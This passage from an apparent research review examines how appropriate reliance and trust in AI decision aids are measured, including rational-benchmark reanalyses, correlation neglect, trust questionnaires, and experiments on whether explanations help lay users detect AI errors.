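However, a reliance loss of zero doesn't mean that the user relied on the AI to the right extent. Suppose a user can't tell the ten cases apart and follows the AI in a random six. They will make 5.2 right decisions on average, with a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 1.2. If they followed the AI every time, they would make six right decisions, but their reliance loss would rise to 1. As with the user who accepted a random 80% of an 80% accurate model's predictions, the "appropriate" level is only appropriate for someone who can choose the right cases. Guo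 and colleagues recognise that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Showing users an explanation doesn't change the rational benchmark. Guo and colleagues reason that an explanation contains no information beyond the case and the prediction, which a rational person would already use fully. In this framework, an explanation is useful only if it brings people's decisions closer to those a rational person would make without it.

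### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of help from an AI. Lai and Tan found that people performed better when the AI gave them more information. But Guo and colleagues found that participants in almost every condition would have done better by simply following the AI. A rational decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' own answers, because the AI was so much more accurate. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than alone.

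Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw the AI's accuracy with participants who saw a heatmap of influential words. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the accuracy figure had a lower discrimination loss. They suggest that the figure helped people tell when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. The figure was the same for every review, so this is a little surprising, but people may have weighed it against their own varying confidence.

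In another experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants achieved complementary performance with or without explanations, and explanations brought no significant improvement. The experimenters suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and they achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline.

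If this is right, adjusting people's overall trust would hardly have helped them. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that convey when the AI tends to be right. They contrast these with methods such as LIME, which describe only how the AI reached its prediction.

In the remaining experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to answer first may therefore bring how often they rely on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

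The participants gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability of re-arrest. Guo and colleagues scored both as 1 minus the squared error, and concluded that people did better with probabilities. The raw scores don't establish this, because someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.75, while someone who guessed yes or no at random would average 0.50. A better reason for their conclusion is that participants with AI scored higher than people predicting unaided when the participants gave probabilities, but not when they answered yes or no.

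### When the user and the AI share evidence

Guo and colleagues' rational person picks one of two answers. In practice, a doctor may combine the classifier's prediction with their own impressions, which can cause errors if both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a patient's fever makes the odds of flu 3 to 1, but the doctor also knows of a negative test that makes flu five times less likely. The doctor puts the odds at 3 to 5, or 38%, and decides against flu. A classifier that uses only the fever then gives a 75% chance of flu. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, they multiply the odds by three again and get 9 to 5, or 64%, which reverses the diagnosis even though the prediction added no new information.

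This mistake is called correlation neglect, and there is some evidence that experts make it. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the dependence between the predictions and their own information.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the benefit of AI assistance as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using that information badly. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger. A later paper by the same group, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, examines how the result depends on trust. It expresses the user's evidence and the AI's as log-odds, ℓ_H and ℓ_A. A user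 who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

ℓ_H + βℓ_A

where β is the user's trust in the AI. At β = 1, the user takes the AI's stated probability at face value, which is the calibrated level. The share of the AI's evidence that the user already has is λ. The capability of each party is τ, and its accuracy when working alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

Kong and colleagues' equations imply that the most accurate level of trust for such a user is

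β* = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − τ_Aλ)

If the AI is less capable than the user and they share some evidence, β* is below 1, because trusting the AI less makes up for counting the shared evidence twice. In the flu example, giving the classifier a quarter of its normal weight would have led the doctor to the right decision, since the odds would have been about 4 to 5. If the AI is more capable than the user, β* is above 1, so reducing trust does harm. A user who understood the overlap would always do best with β = 1.

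Double-counting reduces accuracy in this model, but only slightly. For example, suppose a user who is 76% accurate alone (τ_H = 1) works with an AI that is 69% accurate (τ_A = 0.5), and already knows 90% of the AI's evidence. With full trust, the user's accuracy falls to 75.3%. At the best level of trust, 0.18, it is 76.1%, hardly better than working alone. The equations imply that full trust never lowers a user's accuracy by more than about 1.5 percentage points compared with working alone.

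Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a public dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and a confidence rating, talked to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models much weaker than current ones, and then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after workers talked to the AI, although they gave it only about 28.5% of the weight that a rational person would have given it.

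| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy of workers with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy with simulated calibrated trust | 87.7% | 78.1% |
| Estimated share of evidence in common (λ) | 0.07 | 0.13 |

When a worker and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and scored 2.6 percentage points higher than they did. With Llama, it scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because workers could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, and the simulation could not.

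Both AIs were more accurate than the workers, and the estimated overlap was small, so under the model the workers should have trusted the AI more. These results therefore don't show that low trust is ever best. The overlap estimates are uncertain, since a different method gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing their order. The two methods also gave different estimates of how far workers took the overlap into account, although under both, workers gave the AI about a quarter of the rational weight.

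Some of the apparent undertrust in Kong and colleagues' study may be a reasonable response to having less information than the benchmark uses. They measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts. In 62% of the observations it was right every time or wrong every time, which they converted into odds of about 200 to 1. Workers saw only one conversation and couldn't have known this record.

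### What the benchmark needs

The main practical objection to a rational benchmark is that few experiments record what it requires. Researchers need to know what each user would have answered alone and how likely each answer was to be right. To call a user's choices irrational, they must also give the user enough information to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only ten of the 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition to support that conclusion.

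In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants didn't know that half of the advice was wrong, so even a perfectly rational participant would have had little idea how often to switch. Telling them the classifier's normal accuracy would have misled them about its accuracy on these reviews.

People's own answers are easier to obtain because the two-step design already records them. For datasets without first answers, Berger and colleagues estimated how often people accepted advice by comparing them with a control group that received no advice, much as Schemmer and colleagues suggest. They set the rate to zero if the whole control group agreed with the AI or if the advised group moved away from the AI's answer, so the averages are approximate.

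The probabilities are harder to estimate, because most cases have only one outcome. A particular hotel review is either fake or genuine, so researchers can't tell from that review alone whether the AI had a 70% chance of being right about it. They have to group it with similar reviews, and the benchmark depends on how they do so. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat each case as its own group, so the rational person in effect knows the answer. For the lower bound, they sort cases into clusters and check that the clusters are not too fine by testing them on cases held back from the clustering.

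The upper bound brings back the hindsight that the method was meant to remove. Guo and colleagues used it for their main analyses of the three experiments, but report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The lower bound uses very broad groups, which leave out details that real users can see. The workers who outperformed the simulation with Llama beat a supposedly rational rule of this kind. Reporting both bounds at least shows how much of a user's apparent loss depends on what researchers assume the user could have known.

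## Whether accepting a prediction shows trust

The binary test, the two-step design and the rational benchmark all score users on their decisions, and none includes a question about whether users trust the system. Researchers who call these scores "appropriate trust" assume that a doctor who accepts a prediction of flu trusts it and that a doctor who overrules it does not. Other researchers think that people often follow advice they distrust and reject advice from systems they trust. If they are right, the scores measure appropriate reliance and are weak evidence of trust.

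Researchers have long inferred trust from behaviour. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, an early study defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability. This definition leaves out attitudes, as does Yang and colleagues' definition of appropriate trust. The reasons for defining trust by behaviour are mostly practical, because researchers can check users' choices against the correct answers, and a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whatever the doctor felt about the classifier.

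Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and an attitude is only one of several causes of behaviour, so accepting a prediction does not by itself show trust. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people may follow incorrect advice because they trust the system too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

### Why equal trust can lead to different decisions

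The earlier model of a worker who faces a penalty for relying on an AI also shows how much a choice leaves open. In general form, a user who disagrees with a system follows its advice when

t > s + k

where t is how reliable the user thinks the system is, s is how reliable they think they are themselves, and k is any extra cost of following the advice. The cost is positive if the user expects blame for deferring to a machine, and negative if accepting saves time. The figures below are invented.

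| User | Trust in the system (t) | Self-confidence (s) | Extra cost (k) | Follows the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| Junior doctor who fears blame | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 | No |
| Specialist | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| Specialist with a full waiting room | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.15 | Yes |
| Student who is guessing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

The first four users trust the system equally, but only two accept its prediction. The student trusts the system least but accepts its prediction for lack of a better basis for the decision. An experimenter who saw only the choices would conclude that the student trusted the system more than the specialist did.

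Random assignment solves part of this problem. The group that sees explanations and the group that does not should start with about the same self-confidence and workload, so the explanations must have caused any reliable difference in acceptance. But they may have done so without changing trust. A technical explanation could make doctors less sure of their own judgement, which lowers s, or help them justify their decision if the diagnosis turns out wrong, which lowers k. In both cases, acceptance would rise with no change in t.

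### How researchers measure trust

Of the 65 papers from 2012 to 2022 that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40% measured trust by self-report, 26% by behaviour and 20% by both. Only the papers that used both, about 13, can show whether the two kinds of measure agree. They disagreed in Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 experiment on an expert system. They agreed in a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying targets in combat, where people who didn't know the aid's reliability trusted it less and relied on it less than people who did.

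The review also found that 67.4% of the user studies recruited non-experts. Their acceptance of a prediction is probably weaker evidence of trust, since non-experts often have little confidence in their own answers and may follow a system they think is mediocre. An experienced doctor can rely on their own judgment instead, so accepting a prediction is better evidence that they trust the system, though rejecting one is weaker evidence that they distrust it.

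In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) selected 83 papers from 5,026 search results and compared each experiment with the theory of trust between people. In that theory, trust is an attitude, it involves a positive expectation of the other party, and it requires vulnerability, meaning that the person who trusts has something to lose. They found that researchers often did not build a definition of trust into their experiments, and that the experiments did not fully include these three elements. Some of the studies may therefore have measured something other than trust.

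Vulnerability is the hardest of these to create in a laboratory. Mehrotra and colleagues found an element of risk in 78.3% of the user studies, but a scenario can describe a patient in danger while the participant, an online worker on a fixed fee, loses nothing by getting the diagnosis wrong. Such a participant may click "accept" out of indifference. Vereschak and colleagues recommend giving participants something at stake. Their advice applies to questionnaires as much as to behavioural measures, since people with nothing to lose can say they trust a system without having had to trust it.

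### What the questionnaires ask

Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed several widely used scales in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). In 2020, Andreas Holzinger and colleagues added the System Causability Scale, a quick way to rate how well an explanation conveys causes to its user.

| Scale | What users rate | Examples of what the statements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scale (Hoffman) | The system | Whether it is predictable, reliable and fast, and whether the user is wary of it |
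| Explanation satisfaction scale (Hoffman) | The explanation | Whether it is detailed, complete and useful for the user's goals |
| System Causability Scale (Holzinger) | The explanation | Whether the user understood it without help and found it consistent |

Hoffman's trust scale has eight statements, which users rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It measures how much people trust a system, but a high score can mean that they trust it too much. One statement says that the user can count on the system to be correct all the time. Anyone who understands that a classifier is 90% accurate would have to disagree, so only a user who trusts it too much can get the maximum score. Users who agree that they are wary of the system get a lower score, although a good user of the flu classifier would be wary of some of its predictions. Another statement is about the system's speed, which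 has little to do with whether its predictions are right.

The satisfaction scale comes closer to measuring appropriate trust, because users rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. But a user who has just accepted a wrong diagnosis because of a plausible list of symptoms could still strongly agree that it does.

The System Causability Scale measures the quality of an explanation, such as whether it fits what the user already knows and arrives in good time. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. None of the statements covers whether the prediction was correct or whether the user would act on it. A user who gives a high score could therefore accept or reject any prediction, correct or not, so the scale can't be used to measure trust or reliance.

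### How closely trust ratings follow acceptance

Warren and colleagues measured both in a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and a figure for the model's certainty. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could also open two documents the model had used as evidence.

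Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In early trials, people often read the documents and ignored the model, so an answer that matched the model's verdict would not have shown that they relied on it. The researchers therefore had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. After the last claim, participants filled in a trust questionnaire adapted from a 2002 scale that measures whether consumers trust a website enough to deal with it.

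People who reported more trust used the AI's predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in trust thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in acceptance. The true relationship may be closer, because eight choices are a rough measure of how readily someone accepts advice. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of choices)

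If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the choices 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.425 / √0.45, or 0.63. These reliabilities are illustrative, but even with them, trust would account for only about 40% of the variation in the choices.

It is also unclear whether trust led participants to agree with the system or the reverse. Participants rated their trust after making all their choices, so some may have reported trusting the system because they had just agreed with it several times.

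Warren and colleagues also report that trust and acceptance were negatively correlated in each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which is incompatible with the positive correlation they report overall. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ greatly, and these groups hardly differed in trust or acceptance. The overall figure is more likely to be right because it agrees with the regression published alongside it. The three negative figures may belong to the comparison between trust and use of the evidence documents, since they average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation for that comparison.

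Each participant gave one set of trust ratings for the whole system, so even a much higher correlation wouldn't explain why someone accepted one prediction and rejected the next. Those choices matter most for appropriate trust, and an explanation is supposed to help people make them. As a group, participants accepted 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. They also accepted 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

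Accepting a prediction also did not always require trust. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks a verdict against the documents before using it accepts it because of the evidence. People with less trust reported using the evidence more. Similarly, a careful doctor might distrust the flu classifier, examine the patient, and accept "flu" because the examination confirmed it, which the binary test would record as trust.

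Choosing to do more research was equally ambiguous. Participants could do so because they thought the AI was wrong or because they wanted more information, and only the first reason clearly means they rejected the prediction.

Sun (2026), who helped run the experiment, later included it in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The thesis gives the same correlation of 0.425 but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" because, in Sun's view, the scale, which covers beliefs and intentions, essentially measures reliance on the AI's output. On this reading, the correlation compares how much people say they rely on the system with how much they do, and the experiment has no separate measure of trust. The same answers can apparently count as trust or as reported reliance, depending on the researcher's definition.

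### When attitudes and choices come apart

Trust ratings can differ without any difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. However, donations did not differ between the three conditions.

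This is weaker evidence against behavioural measures than it may seem. How much to donate depends on a person's values, so even a trusted adviser can't settle the question the way a reliable classifier can settle a diagnosis. Donations were also no different when people had no adviser, so the advice had no visible effect that greater trust could have strengthened.

Different kinds of behaviour can also lead to opposite conclusions about trust. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, who received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money depending on the results. Participants followed the AI's recommendations more often, but most chose the human when they could pick an adviser. A researcher would therefore conclude that they trusted the AI more if trust were inferred from following advice,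 but the human more if it were inferred from the choice of adviser. Even if researchers treat behaviour as the objective measure of trust, they still have to decide which behaviour to use.

Advice can influence people for reasons unrelated to trust in its source. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice.

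A press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) describes the difference between AI and human influence in this study as a difference in trust. That may be right, but participants may instead have been persuaded by the chatbot's arguments, and people can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever makes it. The bank's interest gave participants a reason for suspicion, but their choice of fund doesn't show whether they trusted the chatbot despite this or were moved by something other than trust. Explanations raise the same difficulty, because a doctor who finds a list of symptoms medically sound may accept the diagnosis without forming any view of the classifier.

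Rejecting advice is also poor evidence that someone ignored it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received advice that contradicted their own judgement. Advice presented as coming from AI lowered their confidence, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. A person who keeps their answer but becomes less sure of it has probably taken the advice seriously. The binary test and the two-step design would both record only that the person rejected the advice.

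### Experiments that could separate trust from reliance

Part of the dispute is about terminology. If researchers called their scores "appropriate reliance", the objection that acceptance isn't trust would no longer apply, and they could still calculate the scores the same way. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations seemed to change reliance while trust ratings stayed almost the same, which shows why it is useful to keep the terms separate.

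Finding out how much of people's reliance comes from trust would require an experiment that changes the other causes separately. Before participants accept or reject each prediction, researchers could ask them how likely they think it is to be right and how sure they are of their own answer. They could also randomly vary the time available and the penalty for a mistake. If time pressure raised acceptance but left the ratings unchanged, acceptance would be a misleading measure of trust under pressure. If acceptance followed the ratings closely in every condition, researchers could reasonably use it in place of the ratings. Some participants should not have to give ratings, because being asked about trust may make people more careful.

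Experimenters can use bets to measure beliefs through behaviour. Suppose that accepting a correct prediction earns 10 cents, accepting a wrong one loses L cents, and rejecting a prediction earns nothing. By the earlier rule for weighing the two mistakes, someone who cares only about the average payment should accept the prediction if they think it is right with probability above L / (L + 10). The experimenter raises L until the participant stops accepting. If this happens at 40 cents, the participant's estimate is 40/50, or 80%. The method gives participants something to lose, as Vereschak and colleagues recommend, and makes the cost of a mistake known. Many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it, so they would stop too early and seem to trust the system less than they do. Offering the same people bets with known odds would show how much to correct their estimates.

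Researchers can also measure how far advice moves people, which reveals partial reliance that a yes-or-no choice hides. For numerical decisions, a common measure is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An investor who plans to put in $400, receives advice to put in $800 and settles on $600 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Musso and Kappes (2023) studied how much people used advice in two experiments with 138 and 578 participants. They asked people whether they preferred AI or human advisers, and had them play an investment game for real money with advice from one or the other. The games lasted 32 and 26 rounds. Repeated decisions give a steadier measure of reliance than eight choices do, and recording the same people's stated preferences allows a direct comparison between preference and reliance. However, a preference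 between advisers is not a trust rating, because someone may prefer the more trustworthy of two advisers while trusting neither.

Tests of explanations should use behaviour as the main outcome, because an explanation that improves ratings but not decisions has failed. Ratings are most useful for finding out why an explanation failed. If people accept wrong predictions and say they are confident in them, the explanation may be too persuasive, and a different one could help. If they say they doubt the wrong predictions they accept, it is more likely that they lacked time or a better answer, and rewriting the explanation would probably achieve little.

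## Whether explanations help lay users: the experiments

Most behavioural tests of explanations have involved lay users, who have no special training in the task, and their results conflict. The review by Raees and Papangelis found positive, negative and null effects. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations seemed to make people accept more correct advice but not reject more wrong advice.

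### Exposing errors or signalling competence

One hypothesis is that explanations help because a wrong prediction usually comes with a poor explanation, and users notice. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, describe how this could work for a recruiter who uses AI to rate job applicants. Suppose the system gives an applicant a low score and cites weak English. The recruiter checks the CV, finds that the applicant is fluent, and does not follow the score. The explanation helps by showing the recruiter what to check in the CV.

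The sceptical hypothesis is that any explanation, whatever its content, makes a system seem competent. Users may take its mere presence as evidence that the system is trustworthy. They may also feel that they understand the output and so examine it less critically. Explanations can also distract people. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning rather than the case.

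| Hypothesis | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | As much or more | Less | Rises |
| Sceptical | More | More | Stays the same |

The number of right decisions doesn't show which hypothesis is true, because people who accept more advice indiscriminately also make more right decisions if the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 75% of the time and people choose between two options, raising the acceptance rate by ten percentage points for right and wrong advice alike produces five more right decisions in every hundred.

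### Experiments from 2020 and 2021

Early results gave some support to the hypothesis that explanations help lay users. In the leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues, the explanations were example leaves, shown as photographs or as charts of their features, and arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph. They concluded that participants trusted the classifier appropriately when they had an explanation, and that people with the classifier and an understandable explanation made better decisions than either people or the classifier alone. Lay people can use photographs of other leaves directly as evidence, by comparing them with the leaf in question.

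Wang and Yin tested whether four common types of explanation helped people understand a model, recognise when its predictions were uncertain, and calibrate their trust in it. They used two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting what type of forest grew in an area. Participants felt they knew more about reoffending than about forests. The effects differed greatly between the tasks, and on the forest task many of the explanations did not help in any of the three ways.

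Two experiments published in 2021 supported the sceptical hypothesis. Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran one, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Mishra and colleagues report that explanations in this experiment increased people's acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. Buçinca and colleagues ran the other, in which some people answered before seeing the advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Trust is the Same* that answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but also lowered people's reported trust in the AI.

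### More right decisions without better error detection

Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows how explanations can improve decisions without making people noticeably better at finding errors. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers or appraisers. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. The advice came from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose listings on which it was right 75% of the time.

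Half of the participants saw a short written explanation with the advice. Half of those who saw an explanation and half of those who didn't also saw two additional verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, which made four groups of 60. Participants saw the advice straight away, received no feedback and earned a fixed payment. In the table, d′ is calculated from the acceptance rates.

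| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Across the groups, explanations significantly raised acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Since 75% of the advice was correct, the gain on correct advice added 3.5 right decisions per hundred (0.75 × 4.7) and the loss on wrong advice subtracted 0.6 (0.25 × 2.3), for a net gain of about three.

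Mishra and colleagues predicted that explanations would increase the share of right decisions, and the result supports that prediction. They warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. But the experiment doesn't rule out a modest improvement in discrimination. Given the margin of error, the true rejection rate with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, and d′ for all participants rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.35.

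The separate verdicts are a clearer case of persuasion. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants still made about two more right decisions per hundred, because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only half the time, the same changes would have led to 0.6 fewer right decisions per hundred. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were 55% accurate.

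When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was 75% accurate in both situations, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants seem to have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

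All four groups would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in only 9.7%. More persuasion was useful for these participants, but an instruction to follow the AI could have helped them more than any of the displays.

### An effect that became less certain

Two versions of a paper by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, differ on how strong the evidence is that written explanations make errors harder to correct. The relevant experiment used RAVEN puzzles, in which people look at a grid of shapes and choose which of eight pictures completes the pattern. The participants were 100 university students, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's prediction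 by itself or with one of three additions:

- a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- a heatmap showing which parts of the pictures most affected the prediction
- the probability that the model assigned to each answer

Each student who received predictions saw six correct ones and four wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, or how often people overcame a wrong prediction. It was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The April version of their paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, described this difference as highly significant (p < .001), but the test statistic was identical to the one for overall accuracy and was probably a mistake. The August version gives a p-value of .055 and no longer treats the difference as established.

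A p-value of .055 just misses the usual threshold of .05. If the type of help had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about one time in eighteen. The August result is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptical hypothesis, but it isn't evidence against it. The probability group had 20 students. If the explanation group was the same size, the percentages represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80 opportunities.

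Cohen and colleagues selected puzzles separately for each type of help, so that each set had six correct and four wrong predictions. The written explanations accompanied errors by Claude, and the probabilities accompanied errors by DCNet, a model built for such puzzles. Claude's errors may have been harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap in recovery. Comparing explanations with probabilities also doesn't show whether explanations did any harm compared with the prediction alone. None of the additions to the prediction significantly improved overall accuracy.

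An earlier experiment in the same paper avoids the problem with the puzzles, because the same people answered each one three times: alone, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after also seeing an explanation of it. The 27 participants initially disagreed with the AI in 206 cases. The AI was right in 108 of these, and participants had the right answer in 70 of them after seeing the prediction and in 67 after also seeing the explanation. The AI was wrong in the other 98 cases, and participants were right in 33 of them both before and after the explanation. The explanations therefore didn't help participants spot the AI's errors or make them more likely to accept those errors, although people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again.

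Written explanations did much better when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten. ChatGPT's explanations led to the highest accuracy and the highest error recovery, ahead of expert-written explanations and probabilities. This is one of the few recent results that clearly favour the hopeful hypothesis. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that explanations brought no significant improvement on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier experiment, so the advantage of ChatGPT's explanations suggests that how an explanation is written matters.

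### Explanations that contained the error

Hunsicker and colleagues built visible mistakes into their explanations, which favoured the hypothesis that explanations help lay users. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of their suitability, from 0% to 100%. The estimate was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Six graduate students in organisational psychology had rated the applicants beforehand to establish the correct values.

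Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and final grade, affected the estimate. When the estimate was too low, the bars were too low as well. For one applicant, the chart showed the final grade as a strong disadvantage and English as a weakness, but the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

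Participants gave their own ratings on the same scale as the estimates, so the researchers could measure partial acceptance. Their ratings differed on average by about 15 points from accurate estimates and about 27 from inaccurate ones, so they noticed to some extent when an estimate was wrong. The charts made little difference when the estimate was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, people who saw a chart gave ratings closer to the estimate than people who did not.

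This is the opposite of what the hopeful hypothesis predicts. People who saw the charts said they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but they were no more surprised by its wrong estimates. Together, these results fit the sceptical idea that a feeling of understanding can replace checking. However, the effect was small. Seeing a chart accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from inaccurate estimates. The effect also came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted before the experiment that explanations might simply be convincing.

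The result doesn't exactly match the sceptical prediction either, because a chart that made the algorithm look competent should also have brought people closer to its accurate estimates. Participants may have had less room to adjust their ratings in those cases, since they were already fairly close. A chart full of low bars may also have given them specific reasons to think less of the applicant, in which case the content of the explanation persuaded them rather than its mere presence.

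### Experiments that found no effect on decisions

Spillner and colleagues asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict which students would drop out. The 298 participants judged the same 15 students from a table of grades, family background and tuition payments. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them, or 73%. For half of the participants, the system listed three features supporting its prediction and highlighted them in the table. Half of the participants also had to give their own answer before seeing the prediction.

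Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions. Participants agreed with the AI 73.3% of the time and were right 73% of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 82% of correct predictions and about half of the wrong ones. They distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones better than the car buyers did, but were no more accurate than the AI.

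Answering first increased over-reliance, contrary to what Buçinca and colleagues had found. The increase was roughly equivalent to accepting 56% of wrong predictions instead of 45%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. Explanations were also associated with higher reported trust among people who answered first (3.34 out of 5 with explanations, 3.20 without) and lower reported trust among those who didn't (3.09 with, 3.25 without). Two experimenters who each used only one of these procedures could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about explanations and trust.

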